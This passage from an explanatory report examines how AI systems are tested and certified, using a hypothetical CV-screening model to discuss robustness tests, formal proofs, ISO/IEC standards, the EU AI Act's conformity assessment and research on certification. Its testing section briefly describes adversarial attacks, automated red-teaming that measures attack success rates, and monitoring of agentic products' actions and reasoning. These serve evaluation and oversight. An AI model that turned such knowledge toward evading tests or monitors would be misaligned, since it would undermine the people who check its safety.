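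Because the laboratory changed layout and wording together, the company can't tell which caused 60 decisions to change. ISO/IEC's draft requires assessors to examine each perturbation separately where possible, and then test meaningful combinations. If layout alone changes 12 decisions and wording alone changes 40, the company should work on wording first, but the combined figure of 60 is more relevant to an applicant who changes both.

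Adversarial tests look for the inputs on which the model does worst. The tester alters an input and uses the result to choose the next alteration. This better imitates someone who wants to cheat the system. According to Tamponi and colleagues, protection against such attacks is crucial for self-driving cars but not necessarily relevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. Job applicants have a motive to raise their scores, so a CV-screening model needs adversarial tests.

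The result depends heavily on how many attempts the tester makes. If each reworded version of a CV had an independent 6 per cent chance of changing the decision, a tester who tried 20 versions would succeed at least once for 71 per cent of applicants. The real figure would be lower because the attempts wouldn't be independent, since most changes would probably affect applicants near the cut-off. A report should still give the number of attempts, the kinds of change allowed and how much the tester knew about the model.

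A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that there is none, because another tester with more time or a better method might succeed. The tester also chose the attempts to make the system fail, so the success rate doesn't show how often ordinary applicants will meet the problem.

A company may also have to choose between accuracy and robustness. Tamponi and colleagues cite research in which batch normalisation, a common training technique, improved models' accuracy but made some of them easier to attack. If the company announces that a new version is two points more accurate, the employer should ask for new robustness results.

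### What a formal proof covers

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that an output can't change within a defined range of inputs. For one input x, the usual condition, called local robustness, is:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here f is the model's decision, x′ is an altered input, d measures the distance between the two inputs, and ε is the largest distance the proof allows.

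For example, suppose a simple model gives applicants three points for each year of relevant experience and four for each required skill, and selects anyone with at least 30 points. An applicant with six years and four skills scores 34. If her recorded experience could be off by up to one year either way, her lowest possible score is 31, so the decision can't change, and there is no need to test every value in that range. If the error could be a year and a half, her score could fall to 29.5 and the decision could change.

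A neural network combines its inputs in far more complicated ways, so verification software often calculates limits that the output can't exceed. If even the worst limit is on the right side of the cut-off, the proof succeeds. If it isn't, there may be a real failure, or the limits may be too loose. The software can therefore return "unknown" for an applicant whose decision would never change.

A statistical test can't replace the proof, even for one applicant, because the proof shows that no alteration within the range changes the decision. If the laboratory tried 1,000 random alterations of her CV and none changed the decision, up to about 0.3 per cent of the alterations in that range could still change it.

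However, the range of inputs a proof covers can be much narrower than a reader might expect. A rewritten sentence can have the same meaning but a very different numerical form, and no simple measure of numerical distance can identify texts with the same content. One solution is to list the permitted changes. If ten words in a CV each have three approved synonyms, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible versions. A proof could cover all of them, but not a version in which the applicant had reordered two sentences.

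The proof also covers only one CV, so proofs for all 1,000 test CVs would not show whether the decision on the next applicant's CV is robust. A proof does not show that the decision is correct either, because a program that rejects everybody satisfies the condition for every CV and every value of ε. If the proof covers only the neural network, the software that extracts text from a PDF could still lose half a page. Moving a network to hardware that calculates with different numerical precision can also affect its robustness, so ISO/IEC's draft recommends assessing the effect.

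### The ISO/IEC standards on testing

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from ISO/IEC (2021), provides background on existing methods. Part 2, published in 2023, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, according to the scope reproduced in Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. Part 3, a draft on statistical methods, was out for ballot until 27 April 2026, according to ETUC.

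The draft of Part 3 sets firm requirements for procedure. The organisation must identify the risks to robustness, define the domain, choose representative data and justify its thresholds. It must repeat the assessment during use, at intervals that depend on the risk. But the draft sets no thresholds itself, so a company with a lenient threshold and documented reasons for it might well conform, as it might with ISO/IEC 42001. The series covers only neural networks, so it wouldn't apply to a CV-screening model built from decision trees.

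The corresponding document for accuracy is ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification on measuring the performance of models that sort cases into classes. According to Portail Qualité, ISO/IEC is preparing a successor that also covers regression, clustering and recommendation. The addition of recommendation could matter to the CV-screening company, which scores applicants for employers to choose from. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that existing standards on software testing and model evaluation give more weight to procedure than to what performance is acceptable.

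The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing AI systems more generally. Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July 2026. Part 3, a technical specification on verification and validation analysis, has reached the approval stage, according to BSI. ETUC reported a ballot on a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 26582, for assessing the functional correctness of an AI system. Functional correctness is ISO/IEC's broader term for how well a system produces the right results. If members approve and finish the standard, assessors would have a document specifically for judging a system's results.

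### Testing products built on language models

If the company builds its product on a general-purpose language model, the same CV may get different scores on two runs, because such models usually choose their words partly at random. The laboratory must measure this variation before it can interpret any other test. If it runs the 1,000 original CVs twice and 40 decisions differ, it can't attribute all 60 changes in the earlier test to layout and wording, because many would probably have happened anyway. The random changes still matter, because a decision that depends on chance is no better for an applicant than one that depends on layout.

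Repeated runs show which applicants' results depend on chance. If the product selects one applicant in six runs out of ten and another in all ten, chance affects only the first. The laboratory could make its results more consistent by scoring each CV ten times and using the majority decision. But if the product the employer is buying scores each CV only once, those results would overstate its reliability.

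Attack results vary in the same way. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) covers ways of automating red teaming, in which testers imitate attackers. It warns that the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce an unacceptable response, describes one session and may not be reproducible, and it recommends estimating the rate from successive runs. It also objects to comparing products on this rate alone, because the rate depends on whether the attempts suit the product. Attempts written for a banking chatbot, for example, would test a CV-screening tool poorly.

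Besides scores, a language-model product may produce text, such as a summary of each applicant for the recruiter. Paying people to check thousands of summaries for accuracy is expensive, so testers often give the work to a second language model, called a grader.

The grader makes mistakes of its own. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries contain an invented fact. The grader catches 80 per cent of these, or 40, but also wrongly flags 4 per cent of the other 950, or 38. It reports 78 faulty summaries, an error rate of 7.8 per cent when the true rate is 5 per cent. If people have checked a sample and measured the grader's own error rates, the laboratory can correct the figure:

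true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (0.078 − 0.04) ÷ (0.80 − 0.04), or 5 per cent. The correction works only if the grader's error rates are the same on the full set as on the sample. A grader built on the same model as the product may also miss the errors that the product makes, which is a good reason for people to choose and check the sample.

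Some products also use tools. For instance, the company's product might look up a qualification online, open the applicant's earlier applications and draft an email to her. Testing only the final score would miss a case where the product opened the wrong person's file but happened to give a reasonable score. Srivastava and colleagues similarly say that the security of such products depends on monitoring their actions and reasoning as well as their outputs. The laboratory therefore needs a record of each step and a test environment where no real person can receive a mistaken email.

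Small error rates add up over several steps. If a product gets each of five steps right 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole task right only about 90 per cent of the time. Search results can also change from day to day, so the laboratory should save the pages the product retrieved. Otherwise it can't tell whether the model or the search results caused a different decision.

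### Article 15 of the EU AI Act and the draft standards

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it consistently throughout their life cycle. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions. The article sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements.

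"Accuracy" in Article 15 is broader than the 82 per cent in the example. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the Commission's request for standards used the word to mean a system's ability to perform its intended task, as distinct from statistical accuracy. The company may therefore choose other metrics. In its technical documentation, it must name the metrics it uses, explain why they are appropriate, and give the expected accuracy overall and for the groups of people concerned. A report of 82 per cent with no breakdown for women or older applicants would be incomplete.

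The Act also tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues were uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

The European standard meant to supply the detail was split into separate projects on accuracy and robustness during 2026. In February, prEN 18229-2 was a combined draft covering both, and ETUC reported that the drafters were about to send it to the Commission before the public enquiry. By July, Portail Qualité listed prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency", with no part on accuracy or robustness. DIN lists two new projects that began on 4 August, Part 4 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. The European Commission had also listed accuracy and robustness as separate items in its request for standards.

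Some sources still use the old title of Part 2. DIN offers a draft of Part 2, dated January 2027, under the heading "Accuracy and robustness", although its abstract is about transparency. A robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, also refers to prEN 18229-2 by its former title. A company that wants the European requirements on accuracy should follow Part 4, prEN 18229-4. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 will contain requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market.

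A separate draft standard on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, covers inputs designed to make a model fail. It entered public enquiry on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The CV-screening company may therefore have to use one standard for badly scanned CVs and another for CVs designed to trick the model.

### Who should set the threshold

Tamponi and colleagues argue that horizontal standards, which are written for all sectors, leave the most important decisions to the provider. The relevant perturbations depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A general standard can require a provider to test robustness, but the provider chooses the perturbations, the metric and the threshold, so it can choose a test that its model will pass.

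They support this by comparing two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers in one study tested a kidney cancer model with six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. Researchers in the other trained a tuberculosis model on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams compared the same metric before and after the attacks or the switch to American X-rays, but neither test could have replaced the other. Two studies can't show how often similar systems need different tests, but they show that "test for robustness" is too vague an instruction even within medical imaging.

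The Commission's request for standards partly supports their case. It allows specifications for particular domains and, as Tamponi and colleagues read it, standards should offer at least a range of technical options with guidance on choosing among them. They propose general standards for principles and terms, and under these, domain standards that list the likely perturbations. A standard for hiring software could, for example, require tests with scanned CVs, long career breaks and foreign qualifications. A shared repository of tests and benchmarks would be easier to update than the standards.

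The usual reply is that no single threshold suits every use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues support this view by examining four choices behind any accuracy claim: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data and measure of uncertainty to use, and what result to accept. Each choice involves a judgement about which mistakes matter most. In their example, a skin cancer system that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that only assists general practitioners might be acceptable with a lower score. They conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" across all high-risk systems, and expect the standards to focus on procedure.

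Anyone who compares the model with people must still decide whether it should match an average recruiter or the best one. The labels also limit the comparison. If two recruiters agree on only 80 per cent of CVs, a model that agrees with one of them on 82 per cent is doing roughly as well as a second recruiter. A required accuracy of 95 per cent would then mostly test how well the model imitates one recruiter's habits.

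The reply is a good argument against setting one numerical threshold for both tumour detection and CV screening, but a weaker one against a threshold for CV screening alone. Tamponi and colleagues also think that thresholds depend on context, and they want standards at that level. Even for CV screening, the threshold might need to vary with how the software is used. If 6 per cent of decisions depend on layout and wording, the harm is greater when the software rejects people automatically than when a recruiter reads every CV anyway.

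A common limit is easiest to justify when the perturbation leaves the content unchanged. Employers can reasonably disagree about how to weigh a missed candidate against a wasted interview, but none benefits when a decision depends on the number of columns in a CV. They could still disagree about how much to spend on reducing the 6 per cent. If no European standard sets a limit, an employer can set one in its contract, as it can for the impact ratio, and name the alterations it covers.

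## The case for requiring both: European law and combined certification

Suppose the employer makes its contract depend on an outside test. In March a laboratory runs version 30 of the CV-screening model on an agreed set of CVs and finds an impact ratio of 0.84, so the employer signs. In April the company retrains the model on CVs from a new client, a building firm that has nearly always hired men, and the ratio falls to 0.65. The laboratory's report is still correct about version 30, but it doesn't cover version 34, which the employer is now using.

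An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not have prevented this either. If the company's own threshold is 0.5, its staff could follow the release procedure exactly and still send out version 34.

People who want both checks argue that neither can replace the other. The laboratory's test shows what one version did, and the management system determines whether anyone repeats that test on version 34, who reads the result and who can stop the release. But an auditor who finds all this in order still hasn't measured the ratio. Some of the people who discussed the ISO/IEC draft guide in 2024 thought the best basis for trust was to certify both the AI system, as a product, and the management system of the organisation behind it.

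The combination also takes less outside work than having outsiders test every version. If one outside test takes four working days, testing all 52 versions the company releases in a year would take 208 days. An audit starting at seven days, plus one outside test, would take about 11 days. The company's own staff would run the test on the other 51 versions, and the auditor would check a sample of their reports.

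This only works if the company's release procedure uses the same test as the laboratory, with a threshold at least as high. Otherwise, a good audit gives the employer no reason to expect another result of 0.84.

### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU AI Act includes both kinds of requirement. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for high-risk AI systems, and Article 17 requires their providers to have a quality management system.

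| Article | Subject | What the CV-screening company needs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Tests against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand |
| 10 | Data | Datasets that suit the applicants and countries it serves |
| 11 | Technical documentation | An up-to-date file on the model, including signed test reports |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Software that automatically logs events while it runs |
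| 13 | Transparency | Instructions that explain to employers what the scores mean and where the model is weak |
| 14 | Human oversight | A way for recruiters to question, ignore or overrule a score |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Suitable performance throughout the model's life |
| 17 | Quality management system | Written procedures for all of this, and people responsible for them |

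Article 17(1) lists 13 things that the quality management system must include, among them a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for managing changes to the AI system, and tests before, during and after development at a stated frequency. The company must also have procedures for monitoring the model after sale and reporting serious incidents. These procedures should have revealed the problem with version 34.

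The requirements for the system and those for the company partly overlap. Article 9 is among the requirements for the system, but it describes a process that the company must run for as long as the model is in use. Article 17 makes that process part of the quality management system.

Article 9 also bears on the lenient threshold, because it requires the company to test the model against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the model's intended purpose. The company still chooses the numbers, but a regulator could argue that an impact ratio threshold of 0.5 is not appropriate for choosing whom to interview.

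### Self-assessment or a notified body

The Act has two assessment procedures of its own. Under Annex VI, the provider assesses itself. Under Annex VII, a notified body (an assessor designated by a member state) examines both the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation.

| | Annex VI | Annex VII |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | The provider verifies that it complies with Article 17 | The notified body assesses and approves it, then audits it periodically |
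| AI system | The provider examines its own technical documentation against the requirements for the system | The notified body examines the documentation and can require more evidence or further tests |
| If the provider's tests are unsatisfactory | The provider has to notice this itself | The notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate |
| Development and monitoring | The provider verifies that both are consistent with the documentation | The notified body can visit the premises and run additional tests during its audits |
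| Statement | The provider's declaration of conformity | The notified body's certificate, followed by the provider's declaration |

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues at the German Accreditation Body, which accredits assessors, mapped the procedures to the types of high-risk system in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). They explain that providers of employment systems must follow Annex VI, which involves no notified body. The same rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, covers seven of the eight areas in the Act's list of high-risk uses, including education and law enforcement.

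The CV-screening company must therefore meet requirements for both its model and its organisation, but no outside body has to check either before the model goes on sale. The company can't easily avoid high-risk status. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, but the model's scores largely decide who gets an interview. The exemption also doesn't cover systems that profile people, and scoring applicants almost certainly counts as profiling.

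Suppose the company tested fairness on only 40 CVs. Under Annex VII, a notified body could demand a larger test or run one itself, but under Annex VI any objection to the sample would have to come from colleagues of the people who chose it.

The company then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking to its product, in digital form if it supplies the software online. Buyers could easily misread the marking as a sign of outside review, but the company must attach it even though no outsider has looked at the model. The company may not put its certifier's mark on the product, although an independent auditor has visited its offices. When a notified body has taken part, its identification number follows the CE marking, so an employer that sees no number should assume that the company assessed itself.

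Biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, are the exception on the list. Their providers may choose to assess their own systems if they fully apply harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they must use a notified body. Each new harmonised standard therefore makes it easier for these providers to do without an outside assessor.

The Act's recitals defend the limited use of notified bodies, at least for an initial phase, by pointing to the different kinds of risk involved and to existing certifiers' experience, which is mostly in product safety. That is a reasonable argument for starting slowly, since an assessor who knows lifts or toys may not notice a badly designed fairness test, but it leaves job applicants relying on the company's own judgement in the meantime. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can later move hiring and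 the other self-assessed uses to all or part of Annex VII, but it must consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

### The European standard for quality management

In July 2026, CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286:2026, a standard for the quality management systems that Article 17 requires. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), they adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

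The citation creates a presumption of conformity. If the CV-screening company meets the standard, authorities must assume, unless they can show otherwise, that it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company does not need a certificate for this. The standard is voluntary, so the company may instead comply with Article 17 in its own way and explain how.

The presumption covers only Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. It does not cover what the documentation has to contain, Article 10 on data, or Article 15 on accuracy and robustness, so a company could meet EN 18286 in full and still sell a model that violates Articles 10 and 15.

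CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard gives companies a clearer way to demonstrate conformity with the AI Act, "especially Article 17". But a claim of conformity with EN 18286 would not give employers the model's selection rates either.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets its own objectives. According to iTeh Standards' *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, EN 18286 is instead meant to help organisations meet "applicable regulatory requirements", and is primarily for those that sell high-risk AI systems or put them into service. ISO/IEC 42001 is also for organisations that only use AI, so the employer could be certified too.

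The CV-screening company might satisfy an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor by adopting only the objective of reviewing outcomes for women every quarter. Under Article 17, it would also need everything on the Act's list, and it could not leave out an item even if its own risk assessment showed no need for it.

Neither standard sets a minimum impact ratio. But a company that follows EN 18286 must aim its procedures at compliance with the Act, so "we met our own target" is a weaker defence than under ISO/IEC 42001. The company should be able to reuse many of the records from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, such as the list of responsible managers and the log of corrected faults. The certificate gives no presumption of conformity with Article 17, even though CEN has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, because the Commission's citation is for EN 18286.

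### The missing product standards and the new deadlines

In early December 2026, the European standards on the AI system itself, which assessors would use to judge the model, were still drafts or projects. They include prEN 18228 on risk management and the standards on datasets, bias, cybersecurity, accuracy, robustness, transparency, logging and human oversight. The first European standard to support the Act therefore concerns the organisation.

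Lawmakers postponed the deadlines partly for this reason. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, state that the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
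| Products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished. If the standard on datasets is unfinished in December 2027, the CV-screening company will still have to comply with Article 10, and will have to justify its own measure of representativeness. The company would take a risk by spending the coming year perfecting its quality management system just because the standard for it is ready. It can start the slower work on data and testing now, such as collecting more CVs from older applicants.

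### The proposal for joint certification

ISO and IEC are developing voluntary guidance for use outside the EU and for companies that want more than self-assessment. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), submitted by the American standards body ANSI, said that certification against ISO/IEC 42001 was well under way and that product certification of AI systems should come next.

The June 2024 working draft used the term "joint certification" for a scheme that includes both product and management-system certification and makes particular use of ISO/IEC 42001. A drafting note recorded four views. Supporters considered joint certification the strongest combination.

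Others thought the idea was sound but the label unnecessary. They pointed out that many product certification schemes already assess the maker's management system, and that a new name might confuse the market. The drafters replied that such schemes may simply accept the maker's certificate, whereas in joint certification the product assessor would examine the relevant controls much more closely. For the CV-screening model, the assessor would check that the company had applied its validation and data controls to the version under assessment, rather than just put its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on file.

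A third group opposed any reliance on management-system requirements and wanted assessors to concentrate on the AI system. An organisation sets its own objectives and does its own risk assessment, and these may "fall short of the level that some stakeholders would expect or accept".

Their objection fits the company with the 0.5 threshold exactly, and it is decisive against any scheme that treats the certificate as evidence that the model is fair. It is weaker against a scheme with its own product requirements, because a scheme that requires a ratio of at least 0.8 would fail a model at 0.6, whatever target the company has set itself. But the scheme must also make the company use 0.8 in its own release procedure. Otherwise the company could pass the test in January and go back to 0.5 for the next 51 versions, while an auditor confirmed each year that it had followed its procedure.

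The remaining group thought the draft gave ISO/IEC 42001 too much prominence, given the AI Act and the Commission's request for European standards, and feared that this would make the guide less flexible. The drafters answered that the guide also had to work in countries with no AI regulation, where schemes would probably be voluntary at first. The group's case has become stronger for companies that sell in the EU, because EN 18286 now has a legal effect there that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks.

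All four groups offered arguments rather than results from schemes that had tried the combination. The project has since become ISO/IEC DIS 42007, a draft international standard that went to ISO's members for comment in 2026. It keeps the original title and broad scope, which is to provide a framework and guidance for developing and running conformity assessment schemes, including certification schemes, for AI systems. Because the document is guidance, each scheme's owner will still have to decide which properties to test and how much weight to give a management-system certificate.

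### How the combination works for medical devices

European assessors already examine medical device makers and their products together. For example, a company that sells software to mark possible tumours on chest scans needs a notified body to assess it under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The most common procedure covers both the company's quality management system and its product.

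The notified body audits the management system at the company's premises and, where appropriate, at its suppliers'. It checks, for example, how the company controls design changes and handles complaints from hospitals. The notified body also examines the software's technical documentation, including verification and validation results and clinical evidence. If a company makes many medium-risk devices, the notified body examines a representative sample of their files. It examines the file for every device in the highest risk class.

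The notified body can require further evidence or tests. After certification, it audits the company at least once a year. It must also make at least one unannounced visit every five years, during which it tests a sample of devices. Sample testing suits physical devices such as syringes better than software, because every copy of a software version is the same. Certificates are valid for up to five years.

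The notified body therefore examines a particular product, but mostly by reviewing evidence that the maker produced. It might read that the software found 94 per cent of tumours in a study of 2,000 scans, and question how the maker chose the scans, without running the software itself. This is less than an independent laboratory would do, but more than the CV-screening company's auditor would do, because the notified body has to judge whether the result is good enough for the device's purpose.

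The AI Act will add to this procedure from August 2028. Under the new Article 43(3) in the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the assessment of such products must cover the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 and the quality management system under Article 17. Several points of Annex VII also apply, including the power to require further tests and the duty to carry out tests when the provider's are unsatisfactory. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the article previously applied the points on technical documentation but not those on the quality management system. Lawmakers have therefore moved closer to requiring both outside checks for AI in medical devices, while leaving hiring software to self-assessment.

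Combined assessment does not guarantee a safe product, and notified bodies have certified medical devices that later injured patients. Jacobs and colleagues also question whether several existing product procedures are suitable for assessing AI. They object that the Act classes an AI product as high-risk only if the older product law already requires a third-party assessment. Lawmakers wrote many of those laws for other hazards, so a product can avoid being classed as high-risk even if its AI component creates a serious new risk.

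### Cost and duplication

Two checks cost more than one, and the CV-screening company may face more than two. Clients might ask for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI. New York clients need a bias audit, EU law will require a self-assessment, and each large employer may want its own laboratory test. The ISO/IEC drafters themselves wanted to discourage "a multiplicity of overlapping certifications", because the expense can keep companies out of the market while adding little value.

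Supporters reply that well-designed schemes can share evidence. A file showing how the company tested version 30 could serve the auditor, the product certifier and the company's own assessment under Annex VI. According to the 2024 proposal, small firms would also save time and money when buying AI systems, because they could rely on a credible certificate instead of investigating each system. If 50 employers each commissioned a four-day test of the same version, they would pay for 200 days of largely identical work. One shared test would be far cheaper, although it could not show how the model treats each employer's own applicants.

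The AI Act lets a small provider use a simplified form for its technical documentation and run a simpler quality management system, which Article 17(2) requires to be proportionate to the organisation's size. The provider must still achieve the rigour and level of protection needed for its AI system to comply. A company with 20 staff could therefore have one manager handle both complaints and incident reports, but it could not use its size as a reason to skip the fairness test.

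Lawmakers made further changes for products that fall under more than one law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equivalent protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements can be limited. Assessors can apply once for designation under several of these laws where those laws provide for it. The Commission must also request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws together. Most of this will help makers of machines and medical devices. The CV-screening company will gain little because it sells a stand-alone hiring product.

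Sharing evidence is easy to defend, but reducing the amount of testing is harder. The ISO/IEC working draft allowed scheme owners to set different levels of technical depth and to take account of whether a company already has a conforming management system. A tester who used this to skip interviewing staff about procedures that an auditor had already checked would lose little information. But if a certified company's model were tested on 100 CVs and an uncertified company's on 1,000, the certificate would have replaced part of the test. An employer would know less about the certified company's model, which is hard to justify to anyone who accepts the argument for both checks.

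### Who writes the standards

Both checks depend on standards to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into criteria an assessor can apply. Outsiders have found it difficult to follow the development of the European standards for the AI Act. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details.

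Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the public should be able to see who writes them and what happens in the meetings. It also claimed that a few large companies dominated the work. The group asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes and working documents, and to require consultants to disclose which clients they represent.

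In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and review the finished standards. Seven of its officials had registered as observers on the joint CEN and CENELEC committee, and about a dozen had helped review all the drafts in February 2025. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months, including on how they involve small companies and civil society. But the Commission described standardisation as a private activity and said it could not interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard followed the required procedure and matched the law. Its staff had told the complainant, in answer to an earlier request, that they held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

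The standards bodies point to the organisations that do take part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The public can also comment on drafts at the enquiry stage. These safeguards are real, but outsiders still can't see which of a consumer group's proposals the committee rejected. People commenting on the bias draft, for example, could read its provisions on error tolerances without knowing who had argued that providers should set their own tolerances.

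The law on access is also unsettled. In a letter of 30 April to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman notes that the EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in the disclosure of finished harmonised standards. The court did not decide whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

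The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society participation.

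The European Ombudsman did not support the complainant's broader charge that the Commission had broken its duties, but she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open. Her office announced this on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions leave it to the Commission to persuade the standards bodies. Most of the standards that will govern tests of AI systems are unfinished, so the committees could still open their remaining meetings and papers before they settle the text.

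## Does a certified management system lead to better AI systems?

The arguments for certifying the organisation and for requiring both checks assume that certified companies sell better AI systems. "Better" here has to mean that a system does better when an outsider measures its fairness, data or robustness.

Certified companies might have better AI systems because well-run companies are more likely to apply for certification, because preparing for the audit leads companies to add tests and correct faults, or for both reasons. Their systems might also be no better than those of other companies.

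An employer choosing between two suppliers can use certification as a clue if certified companies' models select women and men at more equal rates on average, whatever the reason. A government considering compulsory certification needs evidence that certification causes the difference, because a badly run company forced to get certified may not resemble the companies that volunteered.

### A study that could separate prediction from cause

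Suppose a laboratory tests the models of many CV-screening companies on the same CVs, once before any company starts preparing for certification and again three years later, when some hold certificates. The average impact ratio for women might follow one of these patterns.

| | Later certified: first test | Later certified: second test | Never certified: first test | Never certified: second test |
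|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification predicts better results but doesn't cause them | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Certification causes better results | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Certification does neither | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The effect of certification is the difference between the two groups' improvements. In the first row, both groups improve by 0.04, so certification added nothing. In the second row, the certified companies improve by 0.10 and the others by 0.04, so the effect is 0.06. A researcher who saw only the second test would find the certified companies ahead by 0.08 in the first row and 0.06 in the second, and might mistakenly credit certification for both leads.

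Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have improved at the same rate without certification. For example, an excellent new head of testing might both improve a company's model and persuade her managers to apply for a certificate. The estimate would then include her improvements in the effect of the audit.

Researchers could solve this problem with a lottery. They would recruit companies that all want a certificate, help a randomly chosen half get one now, and ask the others to wait. The laboratory would use its own CVs and measures, since a company's own threshold might be lenient. It would not know which companies were certified. If impact ratios have a standard deviation of 0.12 across companies, the researchers would need about 90 companies in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.05.

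The standard is new, and BCG said in January 2026 that it was among the first hundred organisations in the world to be certified. If so, there were too few certified organisations across all industries at that time, let alone in CV screening, for a study of this size.

### Research on ISO/IEC 42001 itself

No published study appears to compare the fairness, data or robustness of AI systems from certified and uncertified companies. Most research on the standard is about people's opinions of it.

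*Lessons from businesses adopting the world's first AI Management System standard* (Adams) describes 16 in-depth interviews that BSI, which sells certification, conducted with staff at early adopters of ISO/IEC 42001. The interviewees expected the standard to show them what good practice looks like, help them comply with future laws and reassure customers. Most of the organisations thought they would probably seek certification later, so the interviews provide little evidence about the effect of holding a certificate.

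Many organisations found it hard to list all the places where they used AI, and felt that the standard helped them find uses they might have overlooked. This benefit could plausibly affect the AI systems themselves, because a company can't test a system it doesn't know it has. But the interviews did not establish whether anyone tested the newly discovered systems, or what the tests showed.

*Assessment of the Benefits of the ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System*, by Mazzinghy, Silva and colleagues, ranks the standard's benefits using the opinions of people who work in Brazilian logistics. The ranking shows what these professionals hope for, but the study doesn't measure any AI system.

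*TVS Sidekick* (2025), a case study from a British supply chain company, describes how the company compared the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 with its existing information security system and re-used what it could. The company was also building a monitoring system to record how much people used its AI assistant, by department, job title, user and type of question. It hoped to measure the assistant's effectiveness this way, and called the metrics a starting point for measures of performance and safety. But heavy use is weak evidence of correct answers, because staff may keep using an assistant whose mistakes they don't notice.

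The gap extends beyond this one standard. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models, along with 12 laws and standards, and found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms rather than measured them.

Certification alone won't supply the missing evidence, because certifiers don't have to collect it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) notes that none of the instruments it assessed, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, requires evidence that an AI system benefits the communities it serves.

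A certificate may be worth paying for even if it doesn't lead to a better AI system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a certified management system as evidence of due care in a negligence claim. The CV-screening company could therefore benefit in court from an audit that had no effect on its model's selection rates.

### Older standards for quality and safety

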